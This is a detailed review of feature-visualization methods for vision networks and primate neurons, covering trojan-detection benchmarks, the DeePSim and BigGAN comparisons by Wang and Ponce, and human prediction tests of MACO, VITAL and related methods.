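In their 2023 study, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. For the objects, the researchers relabelled training photographs that already contained them, so the network learned, for example, to associate forks with the class "cicada".

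They then tried to recover the triggers with nine tools. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Two of the tools used an image generator to make patches meant to cause the wrong answer when pasted into photographs. These two were among the best, along with SNAFUE and a search that produced its images with a small network not trained on photographs, but people chose the correct trigger no more than half the time with any tool. The generator-free search from *Feature Visualization* showed no convincing success.

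No tool revealed the styles. A patch is poorly suited to showing a style that covers the whole picture, but tools that optimized whole images also failed, so the failure is not due only to patches or generators.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report a follow-up with four more triggers, which the organizers kept secret. The table shows the guesses of three teams that synthesized images:

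| Trigger and resulting wrong answer | Fine-tuned BigGAN | Patch redrawn by a diffusion model | Pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon, "lawn mower" | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
| Carrot, "drum" | Carrot | Basket | Carrot |
| Chair, "coho salmon" | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Potted plant, "punching bag" | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Christmas tree |

The BigGAN entry found all four triggers and set a new record on the original 12 trojans. This is good evidence that a generator with a fairly narrow range can reveal planted objects. But a difference of one trigger between teams means little, and the rules allowed any method. A fourth team found all four triggers by testing the network's sensitivity to words, without synthesizing any images.

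The diffusion entry, FEUD, produced the most realistic pictures. It first recovers a rough trigger by gradient descent and describes it in words (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). A diffusion model then redraws the trigger using the rough image and the description. Any new detail in the redrawn picture comes from the diffusion model, so researchers should also test that picture on the target network. The pixel-search team chose weak priors for a similar reason, to avoid plausible details that might not reflect what the network had learned.

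The same team found that maximizing the class logit tended to hide triggers behind the stronger, natural features of the class. For "lawn mower", ordinary activation maximization might therefore show mowers and never the spoon, even if the generator can draw spoons. The BigGAN and diffusion teams both steered their searches away from this result by penalizing similarity to the target class, so their success doesn't show that the ordinary method would find the triggers. Casper and colleagues also noted in 2023 that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so natural faults may be harder to find.

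### Planted biases

Pennisi and colleagues deliberately biased a classifier that estimates people's ages from their faces. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs in which everyone in an age group belonged to the same ethnic group. For example, everyone aged 20 to 29 was East Asian, and everyone aged 60 to 69 was White. They report that DiffExplainer's images clearly showed these associations as well as details related to age. However, they knew what to look for and reported no measurements.

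They also argue that DGN-AM can hide biases. For CaffeNet's "bee" unit, DiffExplainer drew flowers without bees, while DGN-AM drew bees. They attribute this to DGN-AM's generator, which they say can only produce images like its training data. The 2016 results contradict the strongest version of that claim, since DGN-AM produced cut-up objects even though its generator had not trained on cut-up photographs. The unit may respond to both bees and flowers, in which case each method shows only part of what activates it. Measuring the unit's activation for real photographs of bees without flowers and flowers without bees would help settle this.

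Li and colleagues planted biases on a larger scale, in 130 object recognition systems. Each system combined an object detector with a second network that checked for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the attribute was missing, the system lowered the detector's score. The researchers then had a language model generate and edit images to look for the bias. This method did not use activation maximization, but its results show how well generated images can reveal a known dependence.

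Ten further systems each had two planted attributes. In five, a high score required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the language model found both in 80% of cases. In the other five, either attribute was enough for a high score, and the model found both in only 20% of cases. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped looking after finding one. A search for a single best image can miss a second feature in the same way. Five systems of each kind are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and Li and colleagues note that errors in the image tools can also affect the results.

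Most of these tests check whether images show a feature that matters. They are less useful for checking whether images also contain features that don't matter, which is the concern with the lawn. Testing this would require two classifiers, one trained on mowers that mostly stand on grass and the other on mowers on many different surfaces. Researchers could first use real photographs to confirm that only the first classifier responds to grass. If the same generator then draws lawns for both, the grass in its pictures is not evidence about either classifier.

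## Comparing two generators on the same neuron

Editing a finished image can reveal content that the generator added, but not content it failed to draw. A second generator that produces a different range of images can help find both. If it produces a very different image that activates the neuron just as strongly, the neuron's response doesn't depend on whatever appears only in the first image. If its image activates the neuron much more, the first generator may have failed to draw something the neuron responds to. Wang and Ponce (2026) made this comparison in macaques by running a DeePSim search and a BigGAN search on the same neuron at the same time.

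### Realistic images against a wide range

Wang and Ponce used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far each generator's images are from photographs. FID compares the average and spread of the features that a classifier computes from two large sets of images. A lower value means the sets are more alike.

| Images compared with ImageNet photographs | FID |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, with the codes of the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 10 |
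| THINGS, a collection of object photographs | 21.8 |
| COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes | 43.6 |
| BigGAN, with random class codes | 44 |
| DeePSim, with random codes | 197 |
| Pink noise | 380 |
| White noise | 416 |

For a search, the value of 44 is more relevant than 10, because the search can blend the 1,000 class codes. Even with blending, BigGAN's images are about as close to ImageNet as COCO's photographs are. The DeePSim value is for random codes, and a search may find codes that give more natural images.

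The ranking reverses when the generators have to reproduce photographs. Wang and Ponce took 101 random photographs and used gradient descent to find the code whose generated image best matched each one. The median pixel correlation between photograph and copy was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colour but put a single human-like figure in the centre.

Some of this gap may come from the search instead of the generator's range. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how much an image changes when its code moves in different directions. For a small step $\delta z$, the squared perceptual distance between the old and new images is approximately

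$$d^2 \approx \delta z^{\top} H \, \delta z,$$

where the matrix $H$ depends on the generator and the current code. In every GAN they tested, a few directions changed the image a great deal and most hardly changed it. In BigGAN, the most effective directions altered things like the size of an animal or the way its head faced, while weaker ones altered the background or shading. Taking $H$ into account made it easier to find a code for a given photograph, so a plain search may underestimate what a generator can draw.

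Because the directions affect the image unequally, the length of a code is also a poor measure of the size of the search. DeePSim's code has 4,096 entries, but about 500 directions account for nearly all the variation in its images.

### Two searches in one session

The experiments used two monkeys with electrodes in V1, V4 and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT). In each session, Wang and Ponce chose one responsive site and ran two CMA-ES searches, one for each generator. Each search began with 30 images. The program mixed the images from both searches in random order and showed each for a tenth of a second. It scored each image by the site's firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, then gave each search only the scores of its own images.

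Because the images were interleaved, a change in the recording or the monkey's attention affected both searches. If the site became 20% less responsive halfway through, both sets of scores would fall. If the searches had run on separate days, such a change would have looked like a difference between generators.

The searches needed different step sizes because the same step in code space changes a BigGAN image far more than a DeePSim image. Wang and Ponce chose the step sizes using network units before the recordings. The initial step was 3.0 for DeePSim and at most 0.4 for BigGAN.

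They collected 170 paired sessions and kept 154 after excluding those with unstable recordings or fewer than 15 generations. These sessions came from 87 electrode locations, one of which they used nine times, so they do not represent 154 independent neurons. Most of the signals were also multi-unit.

### Success in V1, V4 and PIT

A search counted as successful if the response in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

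| | V1 | V4 | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful DeePSim searches | 10 of 10 | 37 of 38 | 67 of 106 |
| Successful BigGAN searches | 0 of 10 | 20 of 38 | 65 of 106 |
| Stronger response in the first generation | BigGAN | BigGAN | BigGAN |
| Stronger response in the last generation | DeePSim | DeePSim | No significant difference |
| Generations for DeePSim to reach 80% of its rise | 10.1 | 14.3 | 22.1 |

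This criterion is somewhat generous, because a long session offers many pairs of generations and one may be high by luck. The pattern remained when Wang and Ponce used the last two generations instead. The criterion also puts BigGAN at a disadvantage, because its first images already evoked stronger responses, leaving less room for improvement. With a looser statistical threshold, two of the ten V1 searches with BigGAN passed.

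The final responses don't have this problem. Wang and Ponce divided each response by the highest average that either search reached in any generation of the session. Where both searches succeeded in V4, the final values were 0.90 for DeePSim and 0.78 for BigGAN. In PIT, they were 0.821 and 0.820.

In PIT, BigGAN also reached its final level sooner, taking 17.7 generations on average compared with 22.3 for DeePSim in the same sessions. BigGAN's shorter code could partly explain this. But code length can't explain why DeePSim took longer in PIT than in V4 while BigGAN didn't.

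The comparison between areas is the strongest part of the study. DeePSim's advantage over BigGAN was large in V1, smaller in V4 and absent in PIT. If DeePSim were simply easier to steer, it should have done better in all three areas. Wang and Ponce conclude that this difference between areas reflects what the neurons respond to. They describe PIT neurons as better aligned with BigGAN's code, meaning that small changes to the code lead smoothly toward stronger responses.

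That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain exactly what BigGAN lacks for V1. Photographs contain edges at every angle, and BigGAN can generate photographs, so it can presumably produce the edges that V1 neurons respond to. The difficulty may be placing one edge within a tiny receptive field when every change to the code alters a whole object. There were also only ten V1 sessions.

The two searches in PIT tended to succeed or fail together, possibly because some sites were more responsive or gave cleaner signals. If both generators fail, a poor recording is a plausible explanation. If only one fails, the generator or its search settings are more likely to be the cause.

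### Equal averages with different timing

The two kinds of image evoked equal average responses in PIT, but the timing differed. After optimization, DeePSim images evoked more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN images evoked more from 110 milliseconds onward. In V4, DeePSim images evoked more firing until about 110 milliseconds, after which the responses were similar.

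Wang and Ponce interpret this as a shift within each response, from texture-like features toward features of objects. If so, the whole object in a BigGAN image may contribute to the later firing, even though a DeePSim image without an object can produce as much firing in total. Equal average responses therefore don't prove that the neuron is responding to the same feature in both images. To find out whether the object matters, a researcher would need to remove or rearrange it and measure the early and late responses separately.

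### A bird and a brown surface

At one PIT site in monkey A, searching with a second generator revealed another kind of image that the site responded to. The DeePSim search began with shapeless textures and ended with a brown curved surface, while the BigGAN search began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. In the last two generations, the images evoked similar firing rates, with no significant difference between the generators.

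This site can respond just as strongly to DeePSim images without a bird or grass. A researcher who used only BigGAN might have concluded that the site responds to birds. Binxu Wang told the Kempner Institute that labels such as "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

Wang and Ponce suggest that the common feature is a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in one image and stands almost alone in the other. This is plausible, but people found the match by looking at the finished images, and most pictures contain a curve somewhere. The match is more specific for a PIT site in monkey B, where the BigGAN image showed a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre and the DeePSim image was a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red area in the same place.

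### Measuring what the pairs share

To test whether such matches are common, Wang and Ponce made an attribution mask for each search. This is a map of the image areas whose content best predicts the site's response:

1. Run all the images from one search through AlexNet, and take the features of its last convolutional layer at each of 13 by 13 positions.
2. For each position, fit a linear model that predicts the site's responses from the features at that position.
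3. Record how well the model fits. The 169 values form the mask.

They then correlated the masks from the two searches. The median correlation was 0.13 for masks from the same site and 0.004 for masks from different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but a correlation of 0.13 means that one mask accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The two groups also overlapped widely, with correlations from -0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from -0.43 to 0.52 for different sites.

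The masks show where the important content is, not what it looks like. A site has the same receptive field in both searches, so its masks might resemble each other even if it responded to a curve in one set of images and a patch of fur in the other. Other measures compare the content more directly:

| What the measure compares | Same site | Different sites |
|---|---|---|
| Position of predictive areas (correlation of masks) | 0.13 | 0.004 |
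| Features that predict the response (correlation of model weights) | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| Best images, as described by a robust ResNet-50 (cosine similarity) | 0.414 | 0.397 |
| Images re-optimized through a fitted model (cosine similarity) | 0.539 | 0.521 |
| Local concentration of perceptual similarity (index) | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |

Wang and Ponce made the re-optimized images by fitting an encoding model to each search's images and responses, then searching for the image with the highest predicted response. They intended this to emphasize the features that mattered. Re-optimization raised the similarity of matched and unmatched pairs by almost the same amount, so the gap stayed at about 0.02.

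Images from the same site are more similar than images from different sites on all five measures, which is some evidence that the generators produced common content. But the differences are very small. For the best images, the gap of 0.017 is about a fifth of the standard deviation. If the similarities roughly follow bell curves, a random same-site pair has about a 56% chance of being more similar than a random pair from different sites, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

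The reported significance should also be treated with caution, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent and the unmatched ones are not. There were 154 matched pairs and 23,562 unmatched pairs. The unmatched pairs combine each DeePSim image with the BigGAN image from every other session, so each image appears in 153 of them. About 46% of them also combine images from different brain areas, such as V1 and PIT, so some of the gap may reflect differences between areas rather than between individual sites. A better comparison would shuffle the pairs only among sites in the same area of the same monkey.

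The measurements could underestimate a real match. The image comparisons included failed searches, whose final images may show little of what activates the site. Spike counts are noisy, and averaging features over much of an image can hide a small shared detail. The study therefore supports a weak average resemblance, but doesn't establish how many sites had a shared feature as clear as the orange-red patch.

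### One shared feature or several preferences

Wang and Ponce favor the interpretation that PIT neurons respond to local features that can occur in many objects. A bird's neck and a brown surface would then activate the same neuron because they share such a feature. Alternatively, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and each generator produces whichever of them it can most easily. Researchers call network units that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. One explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several.

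Another possibility in multi-unit recordings is that the bird and the brown surface activate different cells near the electrode, each responding to only one kind of feature. The combined signal can't distinguish this from a single neuron that responds to both.

The timing of the responses also supports the local interpretation. In 87 sessions where both searches succeeded, images that evoked responses with more similar timing also tended to be more similar as measured by the ResNet. The correlation between differences in timing and image similarity was -0.29, which explains about 9% of the variation. The difference in average firing rate did not predict image similarity. These results fit the idea that similar content evokes similarly timed responses, but some pairs may still activate a site for different reasons. Wang and Ponce accept that superposition may still occur in some time windows.

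Xiao and Kreiman found signs of separate peaks in later network layers by blending codes from two searches with one generator. That test doesn't carry over directly, because there is no halfway point between a DeePSim code and a BigGAN code. Editing the two images would be more informative. With invented firing rates for the bird site, the two interpretations might predict:

| Image | Both images work because of the curve | The site responds to birds and to brown surfaces |
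|---|---|---|
| Bird on grass | 50 | 50 |
| Brown curved surface | 50 | 50 |
| Bird with the curve of its neck flattened | 12 | 46 |
| Curve of the neck alone on grey | 44 | 10 |

Comparing the two generators suggests which part of an image to edit. Editing that part is easier than testing every part of one image, though the edits need the same controls for side effects.

### Small changes around the BigGAN image

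Wang and Ponce also tested what happens when a BigGAN image changes gradually. After a search, they moved from its average final code $\bar z$ along one direction $v_i$ at a time and measured

$$r(\alpha) = f\bigl(G(\bar z + \alpha v_i)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the site's response and $\alpha$ is the distance moved. They adjusted $\alpha$ so that each direction changed the image by similar perceptual amounts. These experiments used the original two monkeys and two more.

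After searches that had strongly raised firing, 342 of 660 directions changed the response significantly. The other 318 did not, although they visibly changed the images. This suggests that many changes to the BigGAN image had little effect on the site's response, so the exact picture should not be treated as the neuron's preference. The test could have missed small effects because each image appeared only five to seven times.

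The shape of the response along a direction also helps show how well the search worked. After strong searches, 52% of the significant curves peaked in the middle and 12% rose or fell steadily, compared with 25% and 36% after weak searches. A steady rise means that the neuron would respond more if the image changed further, so the search stopped before reaching the best image, and its final picture is poor evidence of what the neuron responds to.

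### Network units respond more to DeePSim

Wang and Ponce repeated the comparison on network units. In 97,730 gradient searches on an ordinary and an adversarially robust ResNet-50, the median final activation was 5.22 with DeePSim and 1.115 with BigGAN. They also ran evolutionary searches on four networks, using 50 units from each major layer and ten runs per generator. DeePSim reached higher activations in every layer, including the output layer, whose units stand for whole object classes. In the robust ResNet-50, the gap was smaller in layers near the output.

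Wang and Ponce attribute this to the known tendency of vision networks to rely on texture. They contrast the result with PIT, where the generators did equally well, and argue that current networks don't capture the flexibility of the primate visual system.

The explanation may be right, but DeePSim's wider range could also account for the higher activation. A class unit might respond to both texture and shape, and DeePSim can exaggerate the unit's preferred features more than a realistic image allows. Exaggeration may increase responses more in network units than in neurons, because neurons have a maximum firing rate and many units have no fixed maximum activation. Higher activation with DeePSim therefore doesn't show that a unit responds to texture alone, or that the DeePSim image better represents what the unit responds to.

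The main limitation, for both neurons and units, is that the two generators differ in several ways at once, and Wang and Ponce did not test these differences separately. The labels "texture" and "object" describe the typical images, not an isolated cause. Comparing generators that differ in only one respect, such as whether training includes class labels, would help identify which differences matter.

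### The same comparison for an artificial unit

A researcher can adapt the design to a unit in a vision network. It is easier there, because a network without random components gives the same activation each time and a program can test thousands of edited images. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose one generator with a wide range and one that draws realistic objects. If possible, choose generators trained on different photographs. DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, so they may share habits such as putting grass under birds.
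2. Choose the search settings for each generator on other units, and then keep them fixed.
3. Run about ten searches per generator from different starting codes. Record the final activations, along with the unit's activations for a fixed set of photographs.
4. Set aside searches that end well below the photographs. Their images may show only what the generator could manage.
5. List the content that appears with both generators and the content that appears with only one.
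6. Measure the similarity of the images, using other units in the same layer for comparison.
7. Remove the shared content from each image, then show it alone on a plain background, and measure the activation each time.

Step 6 needs a realistic upper limit as well as a comparison with unrelated units. In their network runs, Wang and Ponce found that images for the same unit were most similar when they came from the same generator. Images for the same unit from different generators were less similar, and images for different units were least similar. Suppose these three averages are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.40. The two generators then recover

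$$\frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.80 - 0.40} = 25\%$$

of the similarity that repeated searches with one generator show. This is more informative than the value of 0.50 alone, although repeated searches also share the generator's own habits, which raises the upper limit.

The results suggest different next steps:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Similar activations, with one shared part | The unit responds to that part, and much of the rest may be added structure | Remove the part, then show it alone |
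| Similar activations, with nothing obvious in common | The unit has several preferences, or the shared feature is hard to see | Remove parts of each image separately and look for real photographs with the same parts |
| Much lower activation with one generator | Missing structure, or a search that became stuck | Start that generator from a code for the other generator's image |
| The same complete scene from both | The unit needs the scene, or both generators learned the same association | Edit the background in real photographs |

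## Measuring whether the images help predict a unit's responses

Researchers edit images and compare generators to find out whether particular content matters to a unit. They have also measured what people learn from visualizations. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict which of two new images will activate it more.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first prediction test for hidden units. They studied channels of Inception-V1 and used the search from *Feature Visualization*, which has no generator. A trial went as follows:

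1. The participant sees nine synthesized images that activate the unit strongly and nine that make its activation as low as possible.
2. Two photographs from ImageNet appear between them. One is among those that activate the unit most, and the other is among those that activate it least.
3. The participant chooses the photograph that they think activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
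4. The program reveals the right answer.

In the comparison conditions, the reference images were photographs with very high and very low activations, or there were no reference images at all.

Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized images and in 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If we assume participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthesized images and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

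In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesized images. Experts did no better than other people. Choosing units known for clear visualizations made little difference, so an unlucky selection of units doesn't explain the result.

Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage because the participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that visualizations are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good reply if the aim is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the participant has identified the content the unit needs. If a unit responds only to lawn mowers, and the choice is between a mower on a lawn and a teapot, a participant who wrongly thinks the unit detects grass will still choose correctly.

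### Covering part of a photograph

In 2021, the Brendel Group published a harder test that can expose this mistake. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

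For the lawn mower unit, the two tests separate a correct belief from a mistaken one like this:

| Choice | Participant who thinks the unit detects mowers | Participant who thinks it detects grass |
|---|---|---|
| Mower on a lawn, or a teapot | Right | Right |
| Mower covered, or grass covered | Right | Wrong |

The study again used Inception-V1 and the search from *Feature Visualization*. Each condition had 50 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw only one kind of reference image. They chose correctly in 60% of trials without reference images and in about 67% with synthesized images. Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesized images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area. Two of the authors also took the test, and their results were similar.

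Synthesized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. This is evidence against the original argument for synthesis, that it would separate the features that make a unit respond from those that merely appear alongside them. However, the test may not be very sensitive, because accuracy was only 67% even with blurred photographs that showed where the important area was. Some trials may have been too hard whatever the reference images showed.

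Both studies show that photographs are a strong baseline. Neither used a generator, so they don't show how images from DeePSim, BigGAN or a diffusion model would compare.

### Realistic images without a generator

Two newer methods try to make images more natural without a generator. One is MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), the method by Fel and colleagues that keeps the strengths of an image's waves at their averages over real photographs, $\bar r$. It searches only for the phases $\varphi$, which determine where the waves' peaks lie:

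$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Bigl[ a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\bar r\, e^{i\varphi}))\bigr) \Bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves together into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise. The search cannot strengthen the finest waves, so fine speckle cannot build up.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximizing activation altogether. Their method looks for an image whose features are distributed like those of real photographs:

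1. Choose 50 reference images. For a class unit, these are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.
2. Run them through the target network and record each channel's activations at every position, for several layers.
3. Sort each channel's activations from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists over the reference images.
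4. Start from a random image and change its pixels until its own sorted lists match these averages.

For a channel with $P$ positions, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \bigl( z_{(i)} - r_{(i)} \bigr)^2,$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest activation for the synthesized image and $r_{(i)}$ is the corresponding average for the reference images. Suppose a channel has four positions and detects eyes, and its reference list is 0, 0, 1, 5. An image covered in eyes might give 5, 5, 5, 5, with a loss of 16.5. An image with a single eye could give 0, 5, 0, 1, which has a loss of zero once sorted. The loss therefore discourages repeated patterns but does not fix where the eye goes.

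On its own, this matching would also copy irrelevant surroundings. In an example from the paper, many of the photographs that activate a unit that detects a bird's beak also contain grass, which is irrelevant to the unit. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. This weighting is a direct attempt to prevent added structure, and it should remove the grass from the image if the estimate is accurate.

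The standard version for class units omits this weighting. When Görgün and colleagues added it for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed only the cap. They describe the choice of whether to include it as a trade-off between making images easy for people to interpret and keeping them faithful to how the network reaches its decision.

VITAL has no generator, but its reference photographs act as a prior. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, the share of VITAL's images that CLIP recognized as the intended class fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. The target network had not changed, so the photographs must have caused the drop. The target network still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class, so its classifications did not show that the images had become worse.

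### Human scores for MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the Brendel Group's task, using class units from three networks. In a pilot study, participants who saw no visualizations were right in 83% of trials, because one of the squares often covered only background. The researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

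The analysis covered answers from 174 people. With MACO images, the odds of a right answer were 2.5 times as high as with no images, or twice as high if a mask hid the less important areas. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right 79% of the time with the unmasked images and 75% with the masked ones. Images made with the search from *Feature Visualization* gave no significant improvement over no images.

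This is good evidence that more natural images can help people predict a network's behavior. But the test covered only class units, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". A participant who recognized a peacock in the visualization could use everyday knowledge of peacocks to guess which part of the photograph mattered. Images from a generator might do well for the same reason, even if some of their content were irrelevant to the unit. Hidden units often have no familiar name, so recognizing an object may help less with them.

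Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies. In the larger one, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a set of reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but these tasks measure how recognizable the images are, not whether people can predict a unit's responses. A smaller study of 42 people used the task with covered photographs:

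| Method | Right answers, class units | Right answers, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion, which works only for class units | 100% | Not tested |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Search from *Feature Visualization* | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The study covered only four class units and nine hidden units. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for hidden units. If those counts are right, VITAL led MACO by three answers on class units and eight on hidden units. The paper reports no score for people who saw no visualizations. In the pilot study by Fel and colleagues, people without visualizations scored 83%, so the high scores here don't show how much any of the methods helped.

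### What automatic scores miss

Human studies are slow, so researchers also use scores that a program can compute:

| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation reached | How strongly the image activates the unit | Content with no effect on the unit, and invisible perturbations |
| Transfer | Whether other networks assign the image to the intended class | Added content that all the networks associate with the class |
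| Realism | How close the images are to photographs, according to a network's features | Added structure, which can improve the score |
| Similarity of processing | Whether the image activates the same earlier units as photographs do | Added structure that is common in photographs |

How strongly a synthesized image activates its unit is a useful check on the search. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images for 90 hidden units with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. VITAL's images activated the unit more strongly than the photograph in about 56% of comparisons, and MACO's did so in 26%. Because MACO searches for high activation and VITAL doesn't, MACO's low figure suggests that its fixed magnitudes or the search settings limited the activation it could reach.

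Transfer helps detect noise that affects only one network, as it did with encoding models of the brain. For a ResNetV2, Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognized between 82% and 97% of the MACO images, compared with 20% to 64% for the older search. But classifiers trained on the same photographs can share an association between mowers and grass. A faithful image can also transfer poorly. If only the target network has learned to associate outer space with the class "space bar", an image that reveals this mistake will score badly on other networks.

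Realism scores depend on the network that computes them. For MACO images made with a ConvNeXt, Görgün and colleagues obtained an FID of 370 using features from a ResNet-50 and 63 using ConvNeXt's own features. With ResNet-50's features, MACO scored better than the search from *Feature Visualization*, but with ConvNeXt's features it scored slightly worse.

A more serious problem is that adding structure to an image can improve these scores even if the structure doesn't affect the unit. Suppose two images activate the lawn mower unit equally, one showing a mower on plain grey and the other showing a mower on a lawn. If the lawn has no effect on the unit, the grey image shows more accurately what activates it. But the lawn image should get the better realism score because it is closer to real photographs of mowers. A program could get an even better score by returning a random photograph of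 a lawn mower, without using the target network.

Recognition by CLIP has a similar weakness. CLIP recognized 68.2% of VITAL's images for one vision transformer, but 64.8% of real photographs. The synthesized images can't be more real than photographs, so the higher score probably means they show the class more typically.

Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned priors from their benchmark because they would inevitably win on FID. They also warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. Leaving these methods out avoids an uninformative FID result, but it also means the benchmark can't show how MACO compares with a generator on transfer or human prediction.

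### Are synthetic images processed like photographs?

To compare the paths that visualizations and photographs take through an unmodified network, Geirhos and colleagues used Inception-V1's class units, because photographs of the right class were available for each one. For every layer, they ranked the activations caused by a visualization and compared this ranking with the one caused by photographs. They then rescaled the correlation:

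$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{other}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{other}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between a visualization and photographs of its own class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{other}}$ is the correlation between photographs of different classes. For example, correlations of 0.42, 0.60 and 0.40 would give a score of 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes a visualization as it processes photographs of its class, and 0 means that the visualization resembles those photographs no more than photographs of another class do.

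The scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activations for crocodile photographs were as similar to the activations for flower or pizza photographs as to the activations for a crocodile visualization. The scores rose only in the last third.

The comparison includes all the units in a layer, whether or not they affect the class unit. Early layers respond to colours, edges and contrast, which are often unnatural in these visualizations. Some of the difference may therefore come from units that have little effect on the class unit's response.

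Geirhos and colleagues tested only the search from *Feature Visualization*. Images from a realistic generator would probably score higher, especially in early layers, because their colours and textures are more natural. A higher score would make an unusual route through the network less likely, but it would not rule out structure added by the generator, since a network can process a generated lawn just as it processes a photographed one.

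### Misleading images and silent units

Geirhos and colleagues altered networks to produce false visualizations. The circuit that swapped feathers for donuts relied on a detector that distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.5% accuracy. The same detector might miss generated images because they are closer to photographs. But someone who knew which generator an inspector would use could train a new detector on its images, so a generator could make this trick harder without preventing it.

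Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues report in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that visualizations can mislead even when the network's architecture is unchanged, while the photographs that most activate the feature stay largely the same. Comparing a visualization with these photographs is therefore a useful check, whether or not the visualization came from a generator.

Photographs also help identify units that never respond to natural images. In three ordinary ResNets, Geirhos and colleagues found that between 2.3% and 4.4% of units stayed at zero for every photograph in ImageNet's training set. Some whole channels also stayed at zero, and their visualizations looked no different from those of other channels. A clear visualization is therefore not evidence that the network uses the unit to classify photographs.

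A search with a realistic generator might fail to activate a silent unit, because the generator's images are too similar to the photographs that leave the unit at zero. This failure would be a clue that the unit is silent. DeePSim can produce much less natural images, so it might activate the unit and return a misleading picture. Recording the unit's activations for a large set of photographs would show that it is silent, whichever generator is used.

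### What the strongest image can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on prediction. Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and that their activations are 10 and 0. If we predict 5 for any new photograph, we will be wrong by at most 5. No other rule has a better guarantee for every unit, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network. Another unit can always have the same two extreme images but respond differently to the images in between.

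The theorem also covers the simpler question of whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Borowski and colleagues used a similar task, and their participants were right 82% of the time. The two results are compatible because the theorem only rules out a guarantee of useful predictions from visualizing the extremes alone. It concerns the worst possible unit and image, while the experiment used real units and photographs that activated them very strongly or very weakly.

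A generator doesn't remove this limit. It usually finds only the image that activates the unit most among those it can produce, so the viewer may not even know the unit's true maximum. Showing images with intermediate activations, along with their values, would provide some of the missing information.

### A prediction test with generators

None of the prediction studies by Borowski and colleagues, the Brendel Group, Fel and colleagues, or Görgün and colleagues included images from a DeePSim generator, a GAN or a diffusion model. Other studies compared generator-based images but did not measure prediction. In DiG-IN's user study, participants judged how edited photographs looked, and Zhou and colleagues used blinded ratings to measure how clearly a set of images shared a meaning.

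Researchers could adapt the existing test by showing separate groups of people images from DeePSim, a realistic generator, or a generator-free search. Another group would see photographs that strongly activate the units, and one would see no images. All the groups would predict the responses of the same units, including hidden ones.

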